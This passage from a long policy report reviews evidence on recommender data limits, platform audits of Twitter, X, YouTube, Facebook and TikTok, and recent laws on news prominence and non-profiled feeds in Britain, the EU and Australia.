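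The reported outcomes do not measure diversity or polarisation. Everyone also went through the weeks in the same order, so part of the change could be due to a busy week at work or to reporting one's habits every day. A trial that gave half of the participants the less personal feed first would control for these effects.

The study still raises a practical difficulty for data restrictions. If people leave a feed that no longer suits them, its range of opinions matters less than the range wherever they go next. In the Facebook trial of a chronological feed, users moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. People could also spend the time sleeping or reading a newspaper, but only a study that followed them across all their devices could show this.

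### How much history a recommender can lose

Researchers can test data limits without changing anyone's feed by giving a recommender only part of a stored dataset and checking whether it can still predict the rest. Many of these studies respond to European data protection law, which requires companies to process no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. The law does not specify how to work out what data a recommender needs.

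In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested two recommender systems on film ratings from about 2,500 MovieLens users. The systems learned from the full ratings of 70% of these users, then predicted the others' ratings with most of their history withheld. One system looked for people with similar ratings, and the other summarised each person's tastes in 30 numbers.

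Keeping only one randomly chosen rating per person, which hid 99% of the data, raised the first system's typical error from 0.92 to 1.06 stars. The second system's error rose only from 0.82 to 0.88, and its ability to rank films correctly did not measurably change. With 15 ratings per person, the errors were 0.96 and 0.83 respectively.

Some people's recommendations became much worse, which these averages don't show. The effect was least predictable for people who had rated few items and people with unusual tastes. The researchers point out that the law also requires data to be "adequate", which can mean collecting *more* data, particularly about under-represented groups.

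Some people's tastes are harder to predict than others'. Instead of a uniform limit, *What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) looked for the smallest history that would preserve a set level of ranking quality for each person. It used two recommenders and three large datasets, two of films and one of songs. The ranges below cover the best result for each dataset.

| Recommender | History needed for 98% of the original quality | History needed for 100% |
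|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN, an older and simpler method | 16–49% | 88–99.9% |
| EASE, a more accurate one | 49–67% | 98–99% |

Much of the data is needed only for the last 2% of recommendation quality. A regulator could therefore require large cuts in data by accepting a small loss in quality, but would cut almost nothing by letting platforms keep whatever improves their predictions. The amount needed also depends on the software, so a company could justify keeping more data by choosing a system that needs more. Platforms could usually remove a larger proportion of the data of people with longer histories, but the amount needed often differed greatly between two people with equally long histories.

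The procedure also has a privacy drawback, because a company would have to collect everything before it could decide what was unnecessary. The most effective method under strict targets starts with the whole history and tests the effect of leaving out each item.

### What accuracy leaves out

A recommender that keeps its accuracy with less data may show the same things as before or very different ones. Suppose a reader has opened two articles about a new tax, one in favour and one against, and a test hides both from two systems to see whether they recommend them. One system fills its top three places with articles against the tax, with the hidden one first. The other fills them with articles in favour, again with the hidden one first. Both get the same score, but the first would show the reader only criticism of the tax and the second only praise.

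Biega and colleagues' results suggest one way a system could stay accurate while its recommendations become less varied. Their more robust system adjusts its predictions for how highly people generally rate each film and how highly each user generally rates films. When they removed both adjustments, it coped less well with missing data. With little personal data, the system could rely on general opinion. That works well for predicting ratings, since most people like popular films, but it could also lead the system to recommend the same titles to everyone, as on Alibaba. The study did not measure this.

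To decide which of a person's data could be removed, Leysen and colleagues used the system's ranking with full data as the estimate of what that person wanted. A reduced history meets their quality standard if the system still ranks roughly the same items at the top, so users of a platform that met this standard would see nearly what they saw before. That may be good for privacy, but it gives no reason to expect that users would see a wider range of content or that hostility would fall.

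Stored data cannot show how a different ranking would affect polarisation, because they record what people did with the items they saw and contain no survey answers from people who spent a month with a different list. The datasets in these two studies cover films, songs and places, so they also cannot show whether political exposure changed. To measure the effect on polarisation, a platform would have to run the same ranker with people's history for one group and without it for another, then survey both.

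Both studies limited input data but not training data. Leysen and colleagues treat the two as separate problems that will probably need different solutions. Of the studies described so far, the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues comes closest to testing a limit on training data, but it trained chatbots and did not involve a feed.

Researchers could test the effect on exposure fairly simply by training two copies of a news recommender, one on all reactions and one without the most hostile exchanges. They could then count the political posts, insults and sources from each side in the lists the two copies produce. Hostile posts would still be candidates for recommendation, because only the training data would be filtered. A model trained without data on who replies to these posts might rank them lower, or it might predict poorly and show them to more people.

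### The data that plural ranking needs

So far, the arguments against data limits have been that they reduce clicks and let popular items crowd out the rest. In *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) argue instead that a recommender cannot promote a variety of viewpoints without data on which viewpoints articles express and what readers have already seen.

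The datasets that most researchers use have little of this information. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 98 of them used a dataset that Microsoft collected from its MSN News site. It does record which articles people saw but did not open. Two of the other three common datasets, from a Norwegian newspaper and a Brazilian news portal, record only what people clicked, so researchers can't tell whether a reader avoided the other side's articles or never saw them.

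Viewpoints are even harder to identify. No ready-made software does it reliably. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and the results are inconsistent when the labellers aren't experts. Labels also go out of date, and those made for one country don't work well in another, because the positions that matter in a Danish debate about migration differ from those in an American one.

This is a strong argument against assuming that less data means more plurality, but it does not show that plurality requires profiling. A viewpoint label describes an article and reveals nothing about the person reading it. How much personal data a recommender needs depends on the kind of variety it aims for:

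| Aim | Data about articles | Data about the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced list that is the same for everyone | Viewpoints | None |
| Topics that are new to this reader | Topics | What they have already read |
| Balance over several visits | Viewpoints | What the site has already shown them |
| Views that differ from the reader's own | Viewpoints | Their political opinions, stated or inferred |
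| News that reaches groups who get little of it | Topics, format and language | Which groups they belong to |

A strict ban on personal data would leave only the first of these, which is roughly what an editor provides on a homepage. The German trial suggests that new readers click on an editor's choices more than on those of an algorithm that has no data about them. A ban on long-term profiles could still allow the third, as long as the site kept a short record of what it had shown. The fourth requires some of the most sensitive data a platform can hold, although readers could state their politics themselves.

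The last aim involves the hardest choice, because checking whether a recommender serves a minority as well as it serves everyone else requires knowing who belongs to that minority. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek accept that the privacy risk of collecting detailed data on marginalised groups' reading may outweigh the need for diversity. Without such data, however, a site might not notice if its recommender stopped showing a group the news it needs.

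## Audits and internal records of working platforms

In the experiments described so far, researchers built or altered a feed to see what would happen. Audits examine a feed as the platform runs it, by recording what real users receive or by using automated accounts. Platforms also change what their feeds optimise for and which data they use, and some of the results become public through leaks or announcements. This evidence comes from feeds that politicians, publishers and users have already adapted to, which no short trial can reproduce. Its usual weakness is that several things tend to change at once, which makes comparisons difficult.

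### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines how often Twitter's ranking lifted angry and hostile posts. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

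| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these differences remained significant after correction for the 26 outcomes tested. Using GPT-4 to rate the tweets' content produced similar results, so the findings don't depend only on readers being oversensitive.

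The audit is strong evidence that this ranking showed people angrier and more hostile tweets than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have, but much weaker evidence about polarisation. Its participants reported how each tweet made them feel just after they read it, whereas participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported their general feelings towards the parties weeks or months after their feeds changed. The audit's 0.17 standard deviations and the Challenge's 0.027 therefore measure different things. Milli and colleagues say that the reactions they recorded may not last.

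In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues also compared individual accounts. Reuters, the New York Times, CNN, the Associated Press and Fox News all appeared less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while Elon Musk appeared far more often. An older audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos, summarised in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), used automated accounts modelled on different communities and found that Twitter's ranking increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan sources. Both results fit the later field experiment on X, in which the ranked feed contained far less news than the chronological one. The same caution applies about accounts that post frequently.

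### The price of giving people what they ask for

Overall, participants liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Twitter had found in its own tests that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so clicks and considered judgements seem to differ most over politics.

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

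Almost all of this improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about as much towards the opposing party as before. People's feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from those they reported with Twitter's ranking. A platform that adopted this objective could therefore report a calmer feed while showing people a narrower range of opinion.

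A small change to the tie-breaking rule avoided much of that problem. Suppose a reader wants to see fourteen tweets, four of them hostile, and the feed has room for ten. Choosing ten at random keeps about three of the hostile ones on average. Choosing the non-hostile tweets first keeps none, and the reader still gets ten tweets they wanted. When the researchers tried this rule, hostile content fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. However, their pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter had chosen half of it for engagement. A real platform has thousands of candidates, perhaps including civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to see.

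Platforms already use some survey answers in ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that predicting these answers can keep users coming back, though engagement still dominates the ranking formulas.

### Values, replies and party on X

A recommender may learn different things about a person from their likes than from their replies. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants also reported their values, using a psychological scheme of 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. The researchers used a language model to identify which of these values each post expressed.

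The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked feed, and compared the result with each person's own priorities. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), with no difference between the parties, but the posts that the ranking favoured had a weak negative correlation with those values (−0.15).

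| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues scored posts for the values they expressed and did not report how angry the favoured posts were, although 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presented the study as a measurement of anger. The ranking promoted tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted caring and concern for others. A calm post about tradition would count as a mismatch for someone who cares little about tradition.

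Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. People often reply to posts they object to, and X weighted predicted replies heavily, so the recommender may then have shown them more posts of that kind. Democrats could be more exposed to this loop because the most popular posts on X fitted Republican values better than Democratic ones.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The study had 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, which implies only about 65 replies. The comparison also appears to use one set of favoured values for everybody. If so, the party difference could arise because Democrats and Republicans hold different values, even if X had learned nothing from anyone's replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. X could run one by cutting the weight of replies for a random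 half of users. If the explanation is right, the mismatch should shrink in that half, and more so for Democrats.

Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded to 404 Media's story by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that boosting friends' posts in July had cut ragebait about tenfold. He did not say how X defined or counted ragebait, or what it compared to get the tenfold figure. He described the boost as "15x", but the published code only quadruples the relevant reply weight, from 5 to 20, so he may have meant the 15 points added. The change may well have reduced ragebait, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

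Matching feeds to values would carry the same risk as matching them to stated preferences. Epstein told 404 Media that designers would have to watch for "value echo chambers", although he suspects many people value seeing a range of content.

### YouTube's suggestions and viewers' choices

If someone watches ten far-right videos in a row, their viewing record doesn't show whether they went looking for them or YouTube kept suggesting them. Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, help separate the viewer's choices from YouTube's suggestions. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), researchers trained such accounts on videos from one ideology, then recorded the homepage and the chain of "up next" suggestions.

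Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, objected that audits of this kind lack a benchmark. An account trained on partisan videos may receive partisan suggestions, but a person with the same history might have chosen something even more partisan. They therefore gave their accounts the histories of real people, taken from a panel that tracked desktop browsing in the United States.

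For each of 125 people, four accounts watched the same 60 YouTube videos in the same order. The first account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The second always clicked the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Any gap between the first account and the other three reflects the difference between what the person watched and what YouTube suggested.

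On average, the accounts that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The pattern was similar for viewers of mostly far-left content. Suggestions did not become more extreme as the accounts kept clicking.

A second experiment is relevant to proposals to limit how much viewing history a recommender may use. Accounts watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 moderate ones for both groups. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and suggestions there became moderate more slowly for accounts with the longer history. Deleting old viewing records would therefore probably change YouTube's homepage more than its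 sidebar.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, but their benchmark doesn't fully establish this. The real people were using YouTube when they chose those videos, and years of recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The study shows that recommendations were more moderate than what heavy partisans watched, which is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing them towards more extreme videos at that time. It can't show what they would have watched on a YouTube that had never recommended anything. It also doesn't cover phones or the period before YouTube changed its system in 2019 to promote less borderline content, and its accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

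A recommender can moderate extremes and still favour one side. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* audited the platform with 360 accounts divided between six political groups and reached the conclusion in its title. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* also summarises an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who didn't follow them. The two audits fit the earlier suggestion that engagement ranking has no fixed political direction.

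Some audits use accounts with no history. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) tested YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign by opening the National News section of the French homepage without cookies and letting autoplay choose the next four videos. It reports that the recommendations moved from institutional journalism to political extremes. A ban on long-term profiles would leave such a path in place, because YouTube had no past behaviour to profile and the suggestions would still depend on the video just watched.

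### Facebook's weights and what leaked about them

Sock puppets can't show how politicians respond to a ranking, but Facebook's internal documents give some idea, because the company changed its ranking objective for all users in January 2018. The new objective favoured what Facebook called "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that a like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without comment earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty.

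European political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had responded to its ranking change by attacking opponents more. One party's team in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Models of creators assume this kind of adaptation, but short experiments miss it. However, the parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own tactics, and nobody compared them with similar parties whose audiences were not on Facebook.

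Facebook later reversed part of the change. In spring 2020 it stopped rewarding civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In tests, this had reduced the spread of false content. According to the same documents, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it reduced engagement.

Taking away a reward for engagement does not by itself direct attention to good reporting. The Journal reported in 2023 that when Facebook demoted political content more broadly and heavily, publishers it rated as high quality lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. Removing reshares in the 2020 experiment had also cut news from trustworthy sources along with the rest.

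After the 2020 election, Facebook gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of publishers' news. The New York Times reported that CNN, NPR and the Times itself became more visible, while strongly partisan pages on both left and right became less so. Bagchi and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of Facebook's emergency measures, including this one. The change probably improved the average quality of the news people saw, though, as with Add News, it may have disadvantaged small outlets.

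In another test that the Times described, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model on their answers and moved such posts down. People then opened Facebook less often, and the company chose a weaker version that avoided this drop. Like the third feed in the Twitter audit, this test used people's judgements instead of their clicks, but here the company could also see how the change affected use of the platform.

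These records come from tests larger than any outside researcher can run, but neither a leak nor an announcement gives a representative sample of them. Frances Haugen, the former employee who copied the documents the Journal used in 2021, was looking for evidence of harm, and reporters then chose the most newsworthy items. A company's press office looks for evidence of benefit. Suppose ten teams test changes that have no real effect, and each result has a standard error of one point. On average, the best result will show an improvement of about 1.5 points and the worst an equal decline. The company could announce the best result and an employee could leak the worst. Both figures would be genuine, but readers would need to see all ten results to recognise that these were extremes produced by chance.

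### Public broadcasters

Broadcasters that don't depend on advertising have more freedom to choose another objective. At Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio company, editors score stories for news value, and software uses the scores to help order the stories in the company's app. ZDF, one of Germany's national broadcasters, publishes descriptions of the recommenders in its streaming service and tracks how diverse their recommendations are as well as how many people watch.

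Both approaches make the objective easier to inspect than a commercial platform's, and editors' scores need no data about the audience. But a broadcaster mostly recommends its own programmes. Someone who watches a wider range of ZDF documentaries sees more topics and perhaps more viewpoints, but not programmes from more independent organisations.

### Retraining TikTok on American data

TikTok's American service seems to be a rare case of a platform changing its training data. On 22 January 2026 the service passed to a joint venture with mostly American investors, in which its former owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, kept 19.9%. According to the announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of the managing investors, the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the recommender on American users' data. The aim was to protect national security, and nobody promised more varied or less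 hostile feeds.

It is unclear what the venture has done since. In February, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the new investors took over, according to Allyn's (2026) report for NPR. On 6 March, the venture's lawyer wrote to the White House that the venture was retraining the system. Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained on 29 May that the venture had released no timetable or progress report. He asked which models it would retrain, and whether "user data" meant people's behaviour or only their profile details.

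In July the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) stated in its summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the passage it quotes from the March letter says only that the work was under way. The opinion addressed whether federal employees could install the app, and it relied on the company's account. It is evidence that the venture had started retraining the algorithm, but not that it had finished or that anyone outside the venture had checked the result.

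Retraining on one country's data is also different from using less personal data. The venture could retrain the model while keeping every American's full viewing history and the same objective. The predictions would then change only where Americans behave differently from the foreign users whose data the model previously learned from. Markey notes that ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to the venture, so much of the design may be the same.

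Researchers looked for political effects around the handover after users complained of censorship. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* describes reports that TikTok was suppressing political videos. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven co-authors found that posts on the topics they tracked fell almost to zero around the time of a server outage, while total views fell sharply and then began to recover. WBHM's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* adds that the removal of a small number of posts might not show up in such totals. Guinaudeau's study covers the change of owner, and the outage in the same days would have hidden any modest effect of a new model. He told Allyn that subtle changes to the recommender are nearly impossible to detect without more data from the company.

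An earlier audit provides a partial baseline. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used automated accounts and found a skew towards Republican videos. To check whether popularity alone explained the skew, the researchers modelled what TikTok would have recommended based only on views, likes, shares, comments and followers. Repeating the audit now would show whether the skew had changed, but people post and watch different things in an election year. The venture could give a much clearer answer by running the old and new models side by side for randomly chosen users and publishing the political mix each one recommends.

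## Laws, proposed laws and what users choose

A legislature can order platforms to change a real feed for everyone, while researchers usually need a platform's help to do so. Some recent laws and proposals concern what feeds promote. Others let users refuse a feed based on their personal data, or restrict such feeds for children. Most are too new to have produced much evidence, and those already in force leave platforms a lot of freedom in how to comply.

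### Britain's plan to promote trusted news

A prominence rule is a legal duty to make certain providers' content easy to find. British law already reserves the first five channels on a television for public service broadcasters such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, and the Media Act 2024 extends prominence to their apps on smart TVs. In June 2026, the UK government's green paper *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation document that comes before any bill, proposed extending prominence rules to social media.

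For public service programmes in general, the government prefers voluntary deals, such as the one the BBC and YouTube announced in January 2026, and would consider a law only if these fell short. For news, it is exploring legislation that would require social media companies, and possibly video sites, to make trustworthy providers' stories prominent. The plan covers both feeds and searches, according to Reuters' *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news* (2026). In late September, Taylor (2026) still wrote in *'Platforms Will Push Back'* that the government "may" do this, so platforms were not yet required to comply.

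Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) points out that prominence could take different forms. A platform could put a row of news stories at the top of the app and leave the ranking below it alone. It could instead add a bonus to each post from a designated outlet, like the source-quality scores described earlier. If the calm post about the new tax came from a designated broadcaster and the angry one from a campaign group, any bonus above 0.07 would put the calm post first. The bonus would not affect a reader whose candidate posts included nothing from a designated outlet.

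The government wants "outcomes-based" rules that leave the method to the platform, but a single target for all designated news might do little for plurality. If one post in twenty had to come from a designated outlet, a platform that still ranked by engagement could fill those places with whichever one drew the most clicks. That might often be the BBC, whose news already reaches 67% of British adults. Separate minimums for different kinds of outlet would prevent this, much as the polarisation tax does for categories of content, but they would interfere more with what people see.

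### The evidence for prominence

The UK government cites Ofcom research which found that people who get news from public service broadcasters were better at identifying important facts, trusted institutions more and were less polarised than people who don't. This finding has the same weakness as Ofcom's earlier one about social media, because people who are already well informed and trusting may prefer the BBC. It doesn't show what would happen if a platform promoted BBC stories to people who hadn't chosen them.

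The green paper also cites the riots that followed the Southport stabbings in the summer of 2024. Ofcom noted that algorithmic recommendations played a pivotal part in spreading misleading and divisive stories. According to research for the culture department, local media calmed tensions by quoting community and religious leaders and the police. This supports the case for prominence in a crisis, when false stories spread quickly and people look for news they wouldn't normally read. But a local paper might have less of a calming effect on people who come across its stories in a feed than on its existing readers.

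The closest experimental evidence comes from the Add News ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which reduced polarisation slightly but did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Since the main purpose of the British plan is to keep people accurately informed, the result on knowledge is discouraging. The government says it will test ways of achieving prominence before choosing one. It could learn much from measuring what people know and how they feel afterwards, as well as whether they clicked.

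Ofcom's early view in 2022 was that platforms might have to be more open about how they select news and give users more control over it. It has since recommended that platforms and broadcasters work together to make public service content prominent, and that the government consider legislation to support this.

### Who would qualify

The government has not decided what makes a provider trustworthy. It suggests starting from the definition of a "recognised news publisher" in the Online Safety Act 2023. That definition includes broadcasters, as well as British organisations that mainly publish news, have several contributors, exercise editorial control, follow a standards code and handle complaints.

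Most of these conditions concern how an organisation works, and none directly tests its accuracy. A fiercely partisan newspaper could pass if it had a standards code and a complaints desk. A careful reporter working alone to cover a town council would fail because the site has only one contributor. The definition would also include broadcasters that the government has doubts about. The green paper warns that politicians who work as presenters can blur news and polemic on Ofcom-regulated programmes. Ministers may add conditions, such as greater transparency or stricter standards for using AI. These could exclude some weak providers, but small newsrooms would find them harder to afford than the BBC.

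Press Gazette's *News publishers could be made prominent at top of YouTube* reports that the News Media Association, which represents national and regional newspapers, wants the scheme to go beyond public service broadcasters. Widening the list would help plurality among established publishers, but new outlets would still have to build their audiences without the bonus, while designated outlets gained readers and therefore income. Reuters reports that platforms raise a version of this objection, arguing that such rules could override users' choices and disadvantage other creators. Platforms have a commercial interest in making this argument, but reserving a fixed number of places in a feed for designated outlets does leave fewer for everyone else.

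State influence is a more serious worry. A government could define "trustworthy" to exclude a hostile outlet, and an outlet that depends on being classed as trustworthy might soften its reporting to keep that status. Ministers most want the power for emergencies, but the risk is greatest then because the government's own conduct may be part of the story. The Freelance's *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026), published by a branch of the National Union of Journalists, anticipated that some readers would not want to favour "state media" and replied that the alternative is to let YouTube's algorithm decide what news and culture people see.

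That is a good argument against the view that an unregulated feed is neutral, but it doesn't show that ministers should control the list. An independent body could apply published criteria, and rejected outlets could appeal to a court. The government promises an open process with checks and balances, and says it doesn't want to harm plurality by being too prescriptive. It hasn't yet explained who would make the decisions, which Enders Analysis identifies as one of the main difficulties.

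### Europe's duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, is less direct. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on media freedom and pluralism, civic debate and elections. The companies must also consider how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the recommender.

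This avoids an official list of trusted outlets, but nobody has set a target, and a platform can choose its own measure of pluralism. It could report that the average user now sees three outlets instead of two, even if the total number of outlets seen across all users had fallen, as in the earlier example of two readers. Independent auditors check whether companies have complied, but they can't determine whether there is enough plurality without a legal standard.

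Australia's new online safety law, described below, has a narrower purpose. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that the draft's definition of a "safe online environment" greatly limited a duty that had looked broad. For children, the term means protection from harmful material and conduct, which is a different aim from protecting media pluralism or civic debate.

### Letting users choose who ranks

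Some critics would rather break up platforms' control over ranking than regulate how they use it. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed "middleware", independent services that would sit between a platform and its users. Facebook or X would still host the posts and the connections between people, but each user could choose another company, a newspaper or a charity to order the feed. A service that rewards bridging might put the calm post about the tax first, while one whose subscribers want campaigning journalism might put the angry post first. Bluesky already works partly this way.

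This arrangement could support plurality because no single company or minister would decide which outlets are prominent across the whole platform. A service that buried a good newspaper would affect only its own subscribers, who could leave.

However, choice might not widen what each person reads. In the small experiment that gave news readers sliders, the range of political positions in their lists still narrowed. Someone who asks a party-aligned service to rank everything could get a narrower feed than an engagement ranker would produce. Middleware could therefore increase diversity across all users while reducing it within individual feeds, and it might make affective polarisation worse.

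Middleware also has practical problems. Ranking billions of posts is expensive, and a service funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platforms to pursue engagement. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who is sympathetic to the idea, has asked what happens to the privacy of a user's friends, whose posts the new service would have to read. A strict limit on sharing personal data could make good middleware impossible. If most people never changed the setting, the platform would remain the main gatekeeper, so the effect of rules about choice depends heavily on how platforms present that choice.

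### Europe's feed without profiling

Europe has the most developed rule on the use of data in feeds. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the same very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Under Article 27, users must be able to switch versions at any time, using a control they can reach directly from the part of the service where content is ranked.

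Article 38 does not require the version without profiling to be the default or to work well, and it does not stop a company from collecting the data or using them elsewhere. Companies must describe the options in their terms and conditions, but as The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out, they need not raise the subject with users.

Companies have also complied in different ways. When the rules took effect in 2023, Meta offered content from followed accounts in chronological order, while TikTok offered videos that were popular locally and around the world. These options are likely to have opposite effects on how concentrated attention is. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated newest-first feed spread attention more evenly, whereas the trials on Alibaba and Spotify suggest that popularity lists concentrate it. A study that estimated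 a single effect of Article 38 across platforms would therefore average the effects of different kinds of feed.

Most of the legal argument so far has been about whether people can find a non-profiled feed and stay on it. In 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, and other organisations complained to regulators that Meta had made its alternative feeds too hard to find and use. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in Amsterdam on similar grounds. Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section, so anyone who wanted the other feed had to select it again each time.

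On 2 October 2025 the court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to remember their choice. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for a quick decision because the Netherlands was about to hold an election. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that such matters belong with the European Commission and the Irish regulator. The court had to decide whether people had a real choice, not whether the profiled feed changed anyone's opinions, so the ruling is not evidence that it did.

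### Australia's prompt

Australia has gone further in making people aware of the choice. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and the law takes effect in a year. Social media platforms will have to offer an easily found switch that turns off algorithmic feeds, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). A company that breaches its duty of care can be fined A$109 million or up to 5% of its global revenue, and people can sue it.

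In September, the Prime Minister of Australia announced in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they wanted their default feed to show personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out* (2026) described the plan as a way to opt out, and Rintoul's *Social media laws* reported communications minister Anika Wells as saying that the algorithm would not be "opt-in" by default. The Next Web reported that the draft called for platforms to repeat the prompts.

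Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*, a law firm's summary of the draft law, explains that companies would have to provide "user empowerment tools" as the minister directs. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) confirms that the final law requires them. Much will depend on how these tools are designed. Users would probably respond differently to a choice between "posts picked for you" and "a basic feed" than to one between "posts chosen by an algorithm" and "people you follow". Which feed people get if they close the box without answering could matter even more.

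The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had wanted a true opt-in. In August they called for a "strong" opt-in system and backed a separate bill to create one (Australian Greens, 2026, *Greens urge Government to move quickly and pass serious algorithm regulation*). Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts also thought opt-in would have been better.

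In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, one of the university's academics objects that people can opt out of the recommended feed but "cannot opt out of being profiled", because the platform keeps collecting data and can rebuild its picture of a user. The academic wanted a safer default and limits on what recommenders may pursue, which would combine this report's two remedies. Opting out could also have less effect for long-standing users because of their follow lists, which Gauthier and colleagues studied on X.

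Opponents call the law censorship. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). This concern is reasonable for the general duty to prevent harm, but it hardly applies to the feed switch, which removes no posts and leaves the decision to each user. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election, perhaps only months after Australians first use the switch.

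### Opt-in rules and limits for children

A bill from the left-wing Irish party People Before Profit would create a true opt-in by forbidding video platforms to use profiling-based recommenders for adults who have not asked for them (People Before Profit, *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum*, 2026). It would ban recommender algorithms altogether for under-18s and for anyone whose age the platform does not know. Adults would therefore have to establish their age before they could get recommendations, so companies would collect more personal data under a bill meant to limit profiling.

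In the United States, California and New York enacted laws in 2024 that restrict feeds ranked using a minor's data unless a parent agrees. The laws are meant to reduce compulsive use, and neither sets a goal for the range or tone of what children see. The table compares the main rules on data.

| Rule | Status | Feed for someone who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | In force since 2023 | Usually profiled |
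| Australia, feed choice | Passed in November 2026, takes effect in a year | Depends on the design of the prompt |
| Ireland, People Before Profit's bill | Proposed | Not profiled |
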